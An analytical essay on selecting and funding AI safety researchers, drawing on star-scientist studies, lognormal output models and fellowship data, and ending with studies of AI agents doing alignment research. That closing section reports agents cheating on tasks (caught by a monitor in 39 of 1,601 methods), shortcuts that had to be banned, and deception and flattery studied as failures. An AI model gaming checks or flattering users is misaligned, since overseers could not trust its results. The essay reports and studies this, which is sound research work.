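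A few writers in effective altruism reject the claim that impact is heavy-tailed. One argues that projects that do harm, do nothing and do good differ hugely from each other, but that projects that clearly do good don't differ by several orders of magnitude. On that view, a funder should spend more effort avoiding useless and harmful projects than looking for exceptional people. This writer and Ngo could look at the same list of AI safety researchers and papers and still disagree, because the counts don't measure how much good the work did.

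## Whether findings from mature sciences hold in a young field

Most of the evidence on the first four premises comes from large, established sciences. The studies of what happens after star scientists die cover the life sciences. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, according to Azoulay and colleagues, while technical AI safety has about 600 people. Since around 1970, biomedicine has also been doing what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work within a framework they all accept. Many people in AI safety think their field has no such framework yet.

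### Whether alignment is preparadigmatic

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) defines a paradigm as a set of theories, methods, basic assumptions and standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution. By this definition, some parts of alignment are much closer to having a paradigm than others.

The area of AI safety furthest from having a paradigm is probably agent foundations, which studies, in general and often mathematical terms, what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a reference page by a group that does this research, says that the field has no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but that researchers broadly agree on the problems for which they need a paradigm. That leaves room for one school to prevail over the others, which is how Kuhn thought the preparadigmatic stage ends.

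Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability, the tracing of computations inside a model, has a paradigm. Sharkey, who works on it, argues that it has had one from the start because it took nearly all its ideas from neuroscience. In the 1950s, neuroscientists worked out what a brain cell does by finding what excites it most, and interpretability researchers do the same with artificial neurons. Neuroscientists cool part of a brain to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off part of a network. Both fields have also accepted finding a neuron that responds to one celebrity as a contribution.

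Even so, Sharkey thinks the current version of that paradigm is in crisis. He says the first wave of work, from about 2012 to 2021, ran into trouble because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The second wave assumed that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and used sparse dictionary learning to separate those features. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the technique has had mixed results on practical tasks.

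*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more pessimistic about the borrowed methods. It cites a thought experiment in which researchers apply them to a microprocessor, a system that engineers fully understand, and fail to discover how it works. Good measurements can also mislead someone who lacks the right concept. A researcher who had never heard of entropy might find a component that responds both to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and conclude that it does two unrelated jobs. The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey concedes that interpretability could count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning rather than neuroscience, and neither article treats the present concepts as good enough.

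Interpretability researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Some want to judge their methods by measurable effects on safety tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this will select for methods that beat simpler techniques on those tasks, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

Empirical work on language models has the most settled methods. Researchers train or prompt a model, test its behaviour, and compare the result with a baseline, as elsewhere in machine learning. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, calls the move towards this style of work a "partial paradigm shift".

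But researchers who agree on how to run an experiment may still disagree on what it has to show. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that machine learning's standards don't suit safety. A benchmark measures how well a system does on average, while a safety claim is a claim that something will not happen, even if a user or the system itself tries to bring it about. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, the claim depends on the other 0.1%. *Mind the Gap* also reports that critics use the term "safetywashing" for treating benchmarks and red-teaming as substitutes for ethical standards.

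Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With ten papers, the true proportion that do so could still be as high as 28%. One person coded all the papers, with no comparison group from another science. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so ten new chemistry papers might have scored zero too. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that alignment has lower standards than other fields.

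Some researchers doubt that Kuhn's scheme is useful here, because it rests on case studies and because AI safety aims to produce a working system rather than a theory. Duede and Evans note that an inventor only needs to show that a device works when someone rebuilds it, whereas a scientific claim should also hold in other conditions. A safety method has to hold in other conditions too if developers plan to rely on it for systems more capable than any they have tested it on. So the lack of agreed standards is a problem even if AI safety is a kind of engineering.

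On this evidence, "preparadigmatic" describes theoretical alignment fairly well. Empirical work has mostly settled on its methods, but not on how to tell whether those methods have made a system safe. So findings from mature sciences should be a better guide to the empirical work than to the theory.

### One person in a small field

The simplest difference is size. Suppose that output is lognormal, and call the number of people in the field n. The typical top person is z standard deviations above the mean in log output, where Φ(z)ⁿ = 1/2, because there is then an even chance that everyone falls below z. For 100 people z is 2.46, and for 10,000 it is 3.81. The top person's share of all output is about

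e^(σz − σ²/2) / n.

With σ = 1.5 and 100 people, the top person produces e^(1.5 × 2.46), or about 40 times as much as the median person. Average output is about 3.1 times the median, so the whole field produces about 308 times as much as the median person. The top person's share is 40/308, or 13%.

| People in the field | Typical top person, σ = 0.85 | Typical top person, σ = 1.5 | Top five people, σ = 1.5 |
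|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 13% | 44% |
| 600 | 1.5% | 5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

Individual output varies no more in the smaller fields than in the larger ones, and the formula for the top 1%'s share gives about 20% in every row with σ = 1.5. The top person's share is larger in a smaller field only because fewer people contribute to the total. For the same reason, the most prolific person in a nine-person research agenda would typically produce about 40% of its output.

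Size alone could therefore explain much of the contrast in the 2022 study of alignment writing, where the top five authors wrote up to 45% of the articles on alignment foundations but at most 13% of those on language models. If σ were 1.5 in both groups, the top five would write about 44% of the articles in a group of 100 authors and 14% in a group of 1,000. These group sizes are invented, but they show that a few theorists could dominate even if theorists differed no more in ability or output than language-model researchers do. A test of whether output is more concentrated when a field is young would have to follow fields from their beginnings and compare them at equal sizes. Otherwise, the effect of a field's size would look like an effect of its age.

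In a smaller field, the second-best person is also a slightly worse substitute for the best. With σ = 1.5, the typical top person in a field of 100 produces about 1.65 times as much as the typical runner-up, compared with about 1.4 times as much in a field of 10,000.

All this supports the view that a few people matter more in AI safety than in chemistry, but it doesn't help a funder choose those people in advance. The calculation applies to whoever ends up at the top, and in a field of 100 that could easily depend on one lucky project.

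### Citations without an agreed standard

The lack of agreed standards weakens premise 2. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, a trained reader can tell what kind of result a paper contains without knowing who wrote it. One alignment researcher has pointed out that this is much harder in alignment, where readers often need to know an author's background assumptions to understand the work.

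When a field has rival schools, a citation count partly measures the size of the author's school. Suppose one in ten members of a school cites each good paper by another member, and nobody else does. A good paper would get 20 citations in a school of 200 people and two in a school of 20. If the smaller school has the right approach, citation counts will favour the wrong people until some result persuades everyone to switch. That could take a long time in theoretical alignment, where few experiments can settle a dispute.

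Expert opinion may not be much better. Duede and Evans argue that scientists' confirmations of one another's findings become less independent as they share more data, methods and collaborators. If five teams confirm a result using the same model and test questions, together they provide little more evidence than one team would. Recommendations of a young theorist from ten senior researchers likewise provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions if all ten learned the subject from the same few people.

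In AI safety, people can even disagree about whether a successful piece of work helped or harmed the field's aims. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Companies use the method widely, but *What just happened?* argues that the researchers' work mainly made AI systems more capable and more popular. Citation counts don't distinguish between positive and negative contributions.

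The standards also change quickly, which affects premise 3. A physicist's early papers help predict her later success partly because physicists continue to value the same kind of work. Interpretability has been through two waves since about 2012 and may soon begin a third. For an interpretability researcher who began in 2012, an estimate of Q from her first six years of papers won't be available until 2028, year 16 of her career. By then, researchers in the field might care little about her early work.

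### Knowledge that passes from person to person

New knowledge often isn't written down. In *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, Vitanov and Ausloos (2012) describe how it typically starts as tacit knowledge in one person's head, which somebody must put into a form that others can store and pass on. Even a written account may not be enough. Duede and Evans mention the TEA laser, a kind of gas laser that, as of 1975, nobody had managed to build without someone who had built one before.

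While knowledge is in this state, each person who has it matters more, because they also train the next people. If 20 people understand a technique and everyone who understands it trains one more person every two years, 640 people will understand it after ten years. If one of the original 20 leaves at the start, the field will have 32 fewer people after ten years, because it also loses everyone that person would have trained, directly or indirectly. Someone who leaves at the end of the ten years reduces it by only one. A textbook that teaches the technique would remove most of this difference.

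The loss of 32 is an upper limit. If the number of jobs limits the field's growth, the other 19 will probably train people to fill them, and the field will end up about the same size. But the calculation shows why spillovers ought to be larger in a young field. It also suggests that the average effect on established colleagues may be the wrong figure to take from mature sciences. In Germany, the dismissals did more harm to doctoral students than to their professors' colleagues, and AI safety has a high proportion of newcomers.

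### Star scientists in early biotechnology

Biotechnology provides some evidence about what happens when few people know how to use a powerful method. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a way to join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. According to *Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996), the knowledge and skill of the most productive bioscientists had extraordinary scientific and commercial value for some 10 to 15 years afterwards. *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, another version of the paper, attributes this value to both scarce knowledge of the new techniques and a genius for applying them.

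It also reports that these stars were especially protective of their ideas in the early years. They tended to collaborate with people at their own institutions, which slowed the spread of the techniques to other scientists. Companies that wanted to use the discoveries therefore needed the stars to work at the lab bench with company scientists.

NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* describes how Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer identified star scientists using GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences. They counted anyone who by 1990 had reported more than 40 sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries, which gave 327 people, about 0.75% of the scientists in the database. The locations of these scientists predicted where companies entered biotechnology. Brewer said in a Newswise press release that scientists had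 been crucial in getting the technology from laboratories to businesses.

This is the best evidence here that individuals can matter more when a field is new, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to AI safety:

- Companies and stars may both have gathered near the same universities and investors, so a link between their locations is weaker evidence than a sudden death.
- The outcome was the formation of an industry. A region could gain companies because a star lived there even if other scientists would soon have made the star's discoveries.
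- Zucker and her colleagues identified stars by what they had done by 1990, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out in 1973.

Biotechnology was also young in a different way from alignment. The technique was new, but it came out of molecular biology, whose practitioners already agreed about what genes were and how to study them. Everyone could also agree on what counted as a result, because another laboratory can check a genetic sequence. The field was larger too, since if 327 stars were 0.75% of the scientists in the database, there were about 44,000 in all, more than 70 times as many as now do technical AI safety research.

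So the biotechnology evidence fits empirical safety work better than theory. A researcher who knows how to run safety experiments on the largest models may have rare skills that her employer wants to keep private. But if the biotechnology pattern holds, those skills will lose much of their value once they spread. The biotechnology stars were important partly because they learned the techniques early, which others could have done. *Commercializing Knowledge*, by Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, makes a related claim that top academic scientists define a company's technology, "at least following scientific breakthroughs". It isn't clear that AI safety has had a breakthrough like Cohen and Boyer's.

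### Who could step in

A small field has few people who could replace a leading researcher. Suppose each person working on a problem has a 2% chance of solving it in any year. If a researcher leaves and one rival remains, the chance that nobody solves the problem within five years is 90%. With 50 rivals it is under 1%. If the 600 technical researchers were divided evenly among the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's review, each would have about eight rivals, and the chance that none of those rivals solved the problem within five years would be 45%.

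Even eight may be too many for theory, where people in the same agenda often work on different problems. Some alignment researchers have observed that skilled newcomers tend to start their own direction instead of joining an existing one. If that is right, adding people does little to make anyone replaceable. Others reply that the work in agendas such as interpretability and scalable oversight can be divided among many people.

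The field's growth has the opposite effect. If the eight rivals doubled every three years, as technical staff roughly did between 2022 and 2025, they would do about 75 years of work over the next five years instead of 40, and the chance that none of them solves the problem would fall from 45% to 22%. Newcomers may be less able than the people they join, at least at first, so the real fall is probably smaller.

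Machine learning could supply many more safety researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared about 300 alignment researchers, roughly half the present number, with perhaps 100,000 people working on making AI more capable. If 1% of those 100,000 moved into safety, the 1,000 newcomers would outnumber the whole technical field today. In biomedicine, when star scientists died, the outsiders who took up their subjects already shared their basic framework. A machine learning researcher could similarly take over an experiment on language models, but she would find it harder to continue a theorist's work, since she would first have to accept the theorist's view of what the problem is.

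It is also unclear how open AI safety is to outsiders. In biomedicine, tightly knit subfields seemed to attract fewer of them. The wide range of subjects in AI safety should make it easier to enter, but the field is also tightly knit, with many people sharing the same funders, forums and friends.

A leader's reputation may also deter outsiders more when nobody can prove her wrong. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a new paradigm. They think personal rivalry probably matters more in normal science, where few findings are so plainly right that everyone has to accept them. Theoretical alignment also has few such findings.

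### Early leaders and wrong directions

Chance has more influence over a small field than a large one. Vitanov and Ausloos review models in which an idea spreads like an epidemic, and each person working on it can "infect" others. They recommend including chance in the model when the system is small, because random fluctuations can then change the outcome.

Suppose that each supporter of an idea recruits new supporters and eventually gives up on it at constant rates, and recruits 1.5 people on average before giving up. The number of supporters should grow on average, but the idea can still die out early by bad luck. If it starts with m supporters, the probability of this is (1/1.5)^m, which is 67% for one supporter, 13% for five and 0.03% for 20. A single committed person can therefore decide whether a good idea survives its first years, but would make almost no difference to an idea that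 already has 20 supporters.

The number of early researchers can also determine which of two rival approaches dominates. In a simple model, a field starts with one researcher in each of two equally good approaches, and each newcomer picks an approach with a probability equal to its current share of the field. Each approach is then equally likely to end up with the majority. If a charismatic researcher brings four extra people to the first approach at the beginning, its chance of ending up with the majority rises to 97%. If she brings them once each approach has 50 researchers, the chance rises only to 65%.

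An early researcher has just as much influence if her approach is the worse one. Duede and Evans describe how the first people in a field often become influential because their method solved an early problem, as Richard Feynman's diagrams did in physics. Others apply the method first to the cases that suit it best, so its successes become rarer as those cases run out. By then, most of the field may know no other method.

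*What just happened?* argues that something like this went wrong in alignment. It traces the move towards empirical work largely to Paul Christiano, who argued for finding ways to align systems built with existing methods rather than waiting for new insights into intelligence. He and others proposed ways to supervise very capable systems, but according to this account, they and their colleagues mostly did engineering work on human feedback. Together with a project to let models browse the web, that work led to ChatGPT, whose success brought billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI.

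Christiano thinks the work made less difference, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if its developers had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. The history's author replies that human feedback greatly improved the models, and cites an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times its size. The test shows that the method helped, but not that other companies would have taken much longer to produce a popular chatbot. The author also isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He claims only that the field's leaders often produced the opposite of what they intended and that others failed to hold them to account.

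*The Field of AI Alignment* describes another way a field can settle on an approach for reasons other than its merits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of AI implies that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build powerful systems, while some readings of Christiano's view allow that racing may sometimes be good. The head of an AI company who wants to race has an obvious reason to prefer the second view. The article also claims that the field favours researchers who work on easy problems. Both claims come from a critic of the field, and the article doesn't measure either effect. But if they are right, the people whom companies promote and fund may owe some of their influence to having convenient conclusions.

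An early leader in AI safety may therefore have a larger effect than a leader in a mature science, and that effect is more likely to be harmful. Premise 4, that top people are hard to replace, could apply as much to leading the field in a wrong direction as to making a discovery.

### Which findings carry over

The table gives a judgement on each of the main findings from other sciences.

| Finding in other sciences | Does it hold in AI safety? |
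|---|---|
| Output is skewed | Almost certainly, though nobody has measured how much |
| Citations carry information about contribution | Less so, especially in theory |
| Test scores and early records predict later success | Probably for technical skill; unclear for choosing the right problem |
| Collaborators publish less after a star dies | Probably, and the loss may be larger |
| Students suffer more than established colleagues | Probably, and it matters more because the field has so many newcomers |
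| Outsiders continue a lost star's subject | Plausible for empirical work, doubtful for theory |
| Few ordinary results have a second discoverer | Probably, since few people work on each problem |

Losing a collaborator may do more harm in AI safety than in mature sciences because researchers have fewer people to turn to. Having fewer people to turn to may also explain why losing a coauthor hurt German scientists more than American ones. A young theorist whose only close collaborator leaves is probably in a similar position to the German scientists, although she can still talk to a collaborator who has only changed jobs.

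Olympiad scores would probably help a funder identify people who can prove difficult theorems about agents. It is much less clear that they would identify people who can tell which theorems matter for safety, because mathematicians earn publications and prizes for a different skill.

Some of these questions may be impossible to answer with data from AI safety alone. Azoulay's study of collaborators covered 112 deaths, and its estimate of the fall in papers written without the star still ranged from 1% to 10%. AI safety might have ten departures of comparable researchers. With the same amount of variation, the margin of error would be about three times as wide, or roughly 15 percentage points either way, so a real fall of 5% would be indistinguishable from zero. Most departures are also neither sudden nor random. People leave for better jobs or because they have lost faith in a research agenda,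 and in the second case their collaborators might have published less anyway.

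## What the evidence implies for finding and supporting AI safety researchers

Funders of AI safety researchers have to decide how many people to back as well as which ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a funder, their eventual output is lognormally distributed with σ = 1.5, and the funder ranks them with a predictor that correlates 0.5 with log output.

If she backs the 50 people she ranks highest, she can expect about 18.5% of the output that all 1,000 would have produced with her support. Fifty people chosen at random would produce 5%, and the best 50 would produce 44% if she could foresee who they were. If she backs 200 people instead, she can expect about 46%. The extra 150 people would account for about 28% of the output, so they would produce, on average, nearly twice as much as the average applicant.

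Every person she adds raises the total, so where she should stop depends on what a place costs. An applicant who scores z standard deviations above the mean on the predictor can expect to produce

e^(0.75z − 0.28)

times as much as the average applicant. That is 2.6 times for the applicant ranked 50th and 1.4 times for the one ranked 200th, and it reaches the average at rank 354. The funder should go down her list until this figure falls below the cost of a place. The table gives that stopping point for different predictors, with the cost measured against the value of an average applicant's output.

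| Correlation with log output | Output from top 50 | Output from top 200 | People worth backing if a place costs one average applicant's output | If it costs twice that | If it costs four times that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 9% | 30% | 434 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 46% | 354 | 97 | 13 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 55% | 313 | 115 | 28 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 44% | 74% | 227 | 113 | 47 |

If support is cheap, a funder who can't predict research output well should back more people, because she has little reason to think that lower-ranked candidates are worse. If support is expensive, she should back hardly anyone, because she can't identify the people whose work would justify the expense. Whether only exceptional people are worth supporting therefore depends on costs as well as talent.

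### What a place costs

Much of the field's training takes place in short fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. Each fellow receives a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food.

Mentors' time is scarcer than money. Suppose a mentor produces ten times as much as the average applicant would, and spends a tenth of her time on one fellow for ten weeks. She loses a week of work, equal to ten weeks of an average applicant's. If the fellow then spends five years in the field, the mentoring makes up for that loss if it raises an average fellow's output by about 4%. If the fellow leaves after the programme, most of the mentoring is wasted. Giving each fellow less time doesn't avoid the problem, because according to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the mentors who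 provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring.

The value of training depends heavily on whether graduates can find jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from the field's research programmes in 2026. If the field keeps growing as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025, it will add about 440 people in a year. That is roughly one new post for every five fellows, though some people complete more than one fellowship and the headcounts are rough. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security, but most of them probably graduated when there was less competition for jobs.

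*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many take fewer people than they have room for. In the example, the best applicant rejected by a programme with a 3% acceptance rate has an expected output about three times that of the average applicant. Leaving a place empty makes sense only if filling it costs more than that output is worth, or if the programme's predictor is much worse than the one in the example.

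A funder can also use short fellowships as a test. Suppose she gives the top 200 of 1,000 applicants a trial, and what she learns raises the correlation between her ranking and their log output from 0.5 to 0.65. If she then offers long-term support to the best 50, she can expect them to produce just over 24% of the applicants' total output, instead of 18.5% without the trial. Giving all 1,000 applicants a trial would raise this only to 25%. She can therefore get most of the benefit of testing everyone by offering cheap fellowships to a broad group and expensive long-term support to a few of them.

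### The case for narrow selection and the case for breadth

People who favour narrow selection can point out that each of the top 50 in the example is expected to produce twice as much as each of the next 150. They also worry that many weaker entrants would fill a small field's forums and take up its reviewers' time. Ngo's doubts about people who need a lot of persuading also support narrow selection.

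The best reply to the worry about dilution is that a field can admit many people and still demand high standards later. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes this argument and suggests that funders and second-stage programmes such as MATS can stay selective and that forums can adjust their moderation. This works if reviewers agree about quality and have time to judge it. In theoretical alignment they often disagree, and one reviewer spending an hour on each of 1,000 applications would need about 25 working weeks.

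Funding many people is attractive because nobody can rank them reliably. The funder's top 50 has slightly less than an even chance of including the person who turns out to be the most productive of the 1,000, while her top 200 has about an 81% chance. If the correlation is only 0.22, the chances fall to 17% and 44%. *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends a "hits-based approach" if the field is short of ideas, which means making many bets and expecting most to fail. It suggests bounties, contests and incubators for new research agendas, arguing that most smart people are outside the field.

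But someone still has to recognise which projects succeeded. A pharmaceutical company can test many compounds because a trial shows which one works, whereas a funder of alignment theory may not know for ten years which of 200 proposals was right. She could spread her money widely and then give long-term support to whichever ideas became popular.

These arguments suggest that supporting many researchers is more useful where results are easy to check, as in much empirical work. Where results are hard to check, a funder has more reason to limit how many people she supports, but less reason to trust her own ranking of them. Backing a moderate number of people for long enough to develop their ideas seems a reasonable compromise.

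Programmes can search broadly even if they have few places. MATS says in *MATS Autumn 2026 fellowship* that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. A funder may gain more by supporting an overlooked person than an equally promising one whom other programmes would have accepted, since the second would probably have entered the field anyway.

### What to select for

Oettl's findings on immunologists suggest that funders should look for helpful people as well as productive ones. Suppose one researcher produces three units a year and helps nobody. Another produces one unit a year and raises the output of ten colleagues from 1 unit each to 1.25. The second adds 3.5 units in total, although her publication list would show only one.

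In the MATS alumni survey, 72% of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. These are opinions rather than measurements of later output, but they suggest that programmes should consider how applicants treat one another.

A funder could ask an applicant's former colleagues and students to name the people whose advice changed their work, and look at whom they thank in their papers. Oettl's measure worked partly because scientists didn't know their acknowledgements were being counted. If acknowledgements helped people win grants, researchers would trade them, so asking colleagues privately would work better than counting acknowledgements.

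Selecting on expert recommendations can lead a funder to back a single school of thought. Suppose she thinks one of two rival approaches has a 70% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance. She can fund 50 people for five years, and each has a 2% chance per year of solving the problem if their approach is right. If all 50 work on the first approach, the chance of success is 70%, because they will almost certainly succeed if it is right and cannot succeed if it is wrong. If she funds 25 people on each, the chance is 92%. The advantage of splitting shrinks if people are much less likely to succeed, or if far more than 50 are needed.

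How a programme selects people can make it more or less dependent on one school of thought. MATS used to let each research stream, usually led by one mentor, review its own applicants. In summer 2026 it moved to a centralised review, which can let reviewers compare everyone on the same scale but also gives their shared assumptions more influence. Streams still rank applicants at a later stage, which should protect some variety.

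A central score would also let MATS estimate how much difference the fellowship made, by comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold several years later, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants. MATS could also test how well the score predicts output, but it would have to follow applicants across the whole range of scores, including those it rejected.

Research ability is also a poor guide to who is good at other jobs. If its correlation with the ability to run an organisation were 0.3, people in the top 1% for research would on average be only at about the 79th percentile as managers. A programme that admits people for their research and later moves some into management would miss most of the best managers.

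The field seems to need such people. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes interviews in which organisations reported growing demand for Amplifiers, who manage projects, support researchers and turn technical results into action. Some people who hire for the field reply that a researcher can learn to manage on the job, while a manager with no technical training would need years to learn enough to set research priorities. That is a good argument for choosing research directors from among researchers, but a weaker one for choosing fundraisers or policy advocates that way.

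### Choosing a career

The gain that 80,000 Hours expects from moving up a field's percentiles depends on whether they rank people by eventual output or by predictors of it. With σ = 1.5, people at the 95th percentile of output produce 3.3 times as much as those at the 80th, and people at the 90th produce 1.9 times as much. But someone choosing a career knows only her percentile on predictors such as grades or early work. If those have a correlation of 0.5 with log output, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies her expected output by 1.8, and moving to the 90th multiplies it by 1.4. Fit still matters a great deal, but less than comparing finished careers would suggest.

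Her contribution also depends on who would take her place. Suppose she is at the 99th percentile and a programme has 50 places for 1,000 applicants. She can expect to produce 4.3 times as much as the average applicant. If she declines, the 51st applicant takes the place and can expect to produce 2.6 times the average. By accepting, she adds about 1.7 times the average applicant's output, or 40% of what she produces. She would add more if the 51st applicant would do useful work elsewhere, and the full 4.3 if the place would otherwise stay empty.

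### AI systems that do research

All of these calculations assume that people do the research, but AI systems now do some of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. However, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

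*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this work to ten known problems, including deception, flattering users and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and tested it on three to five benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

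For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%.

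The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and differed only by measurement noise, the best score would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Noise can't plausibly explain the gap on deception, but it makes the smaller gaps less reliable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the result is less a direct comparison than evidence for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and humans refine them.

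Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so on problems with good benchmarks, an experienced researcher's judgement about which method to try seems to add little. But people had already made the harder choices when they picked the ten problems, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and banned shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

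Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging hardware and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

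The agents' opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and settled on negative results within hours. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with a different system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

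The study suggests that human judgement is most valuable for recognising that an approach has failed and finding another, skills that neither an Olympiad score nor a list of early papers measures directly. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Developers have also released stronger models since.

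Other research suggests the answer depends on how quickly results can be checked. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate system wrote the code, and compared the models with the best human expert on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the experts' in less than half the computing time, and the leading models' advantage on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The estimate is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all chosen to be easy to check.

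In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents chose their own questions after reading a recent paper. AI reviewers judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. There was little evidence that the agents could tell which of their proposals were most worth running. For one paper, the four larger models all ranked the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

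Agents' tendency to propose similar methods matters to a funder worried about backing a single school. In the Anthropic study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing flattery used one published technique. A thousand agents built on the same model may add less variety than a few people who disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that shared training makes agents' errors more alike, and that training them to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also point out that people judge some alignment questions badly too, such as whether a test result on today's models applies to a more capable one. Human review alone is therefore not enough.

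AI could make recruiting the top researchers matter more or less. In Shockley's model of eight independent abilities, the top 1% of researchers produce about 4% of the output. If AI made everyone equally good at four of the eight, that share would fall to about 3%. But if researchers with better judgement also directed proportionally more agents, the spread in log output due to the other four abilities would double, and the top 1% would produce about 6%. Nobody has measured which is happening.

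In the interviews described in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing agenda. But most of these organisations expected Connectors, who create new research approaches, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine work. A fellowship that trains only Iterators may therefore be preparing people for work that AI will soon do cheaply. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

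Existing predictors are also worst at identifying connectors, so this shift makes narrow selection both more tempting and harder. The field still needs other researchers, because somebody has to check what the agents produce. The agents in the Anthropic study wrote up 1,601 methods, and a monitor caught cheating in 39 of them. Reading all 1,601 write-ups at an hour each would take one person 40 working weeks. A good number of careful researchers could share that work, and few of them would have to be exceptional.
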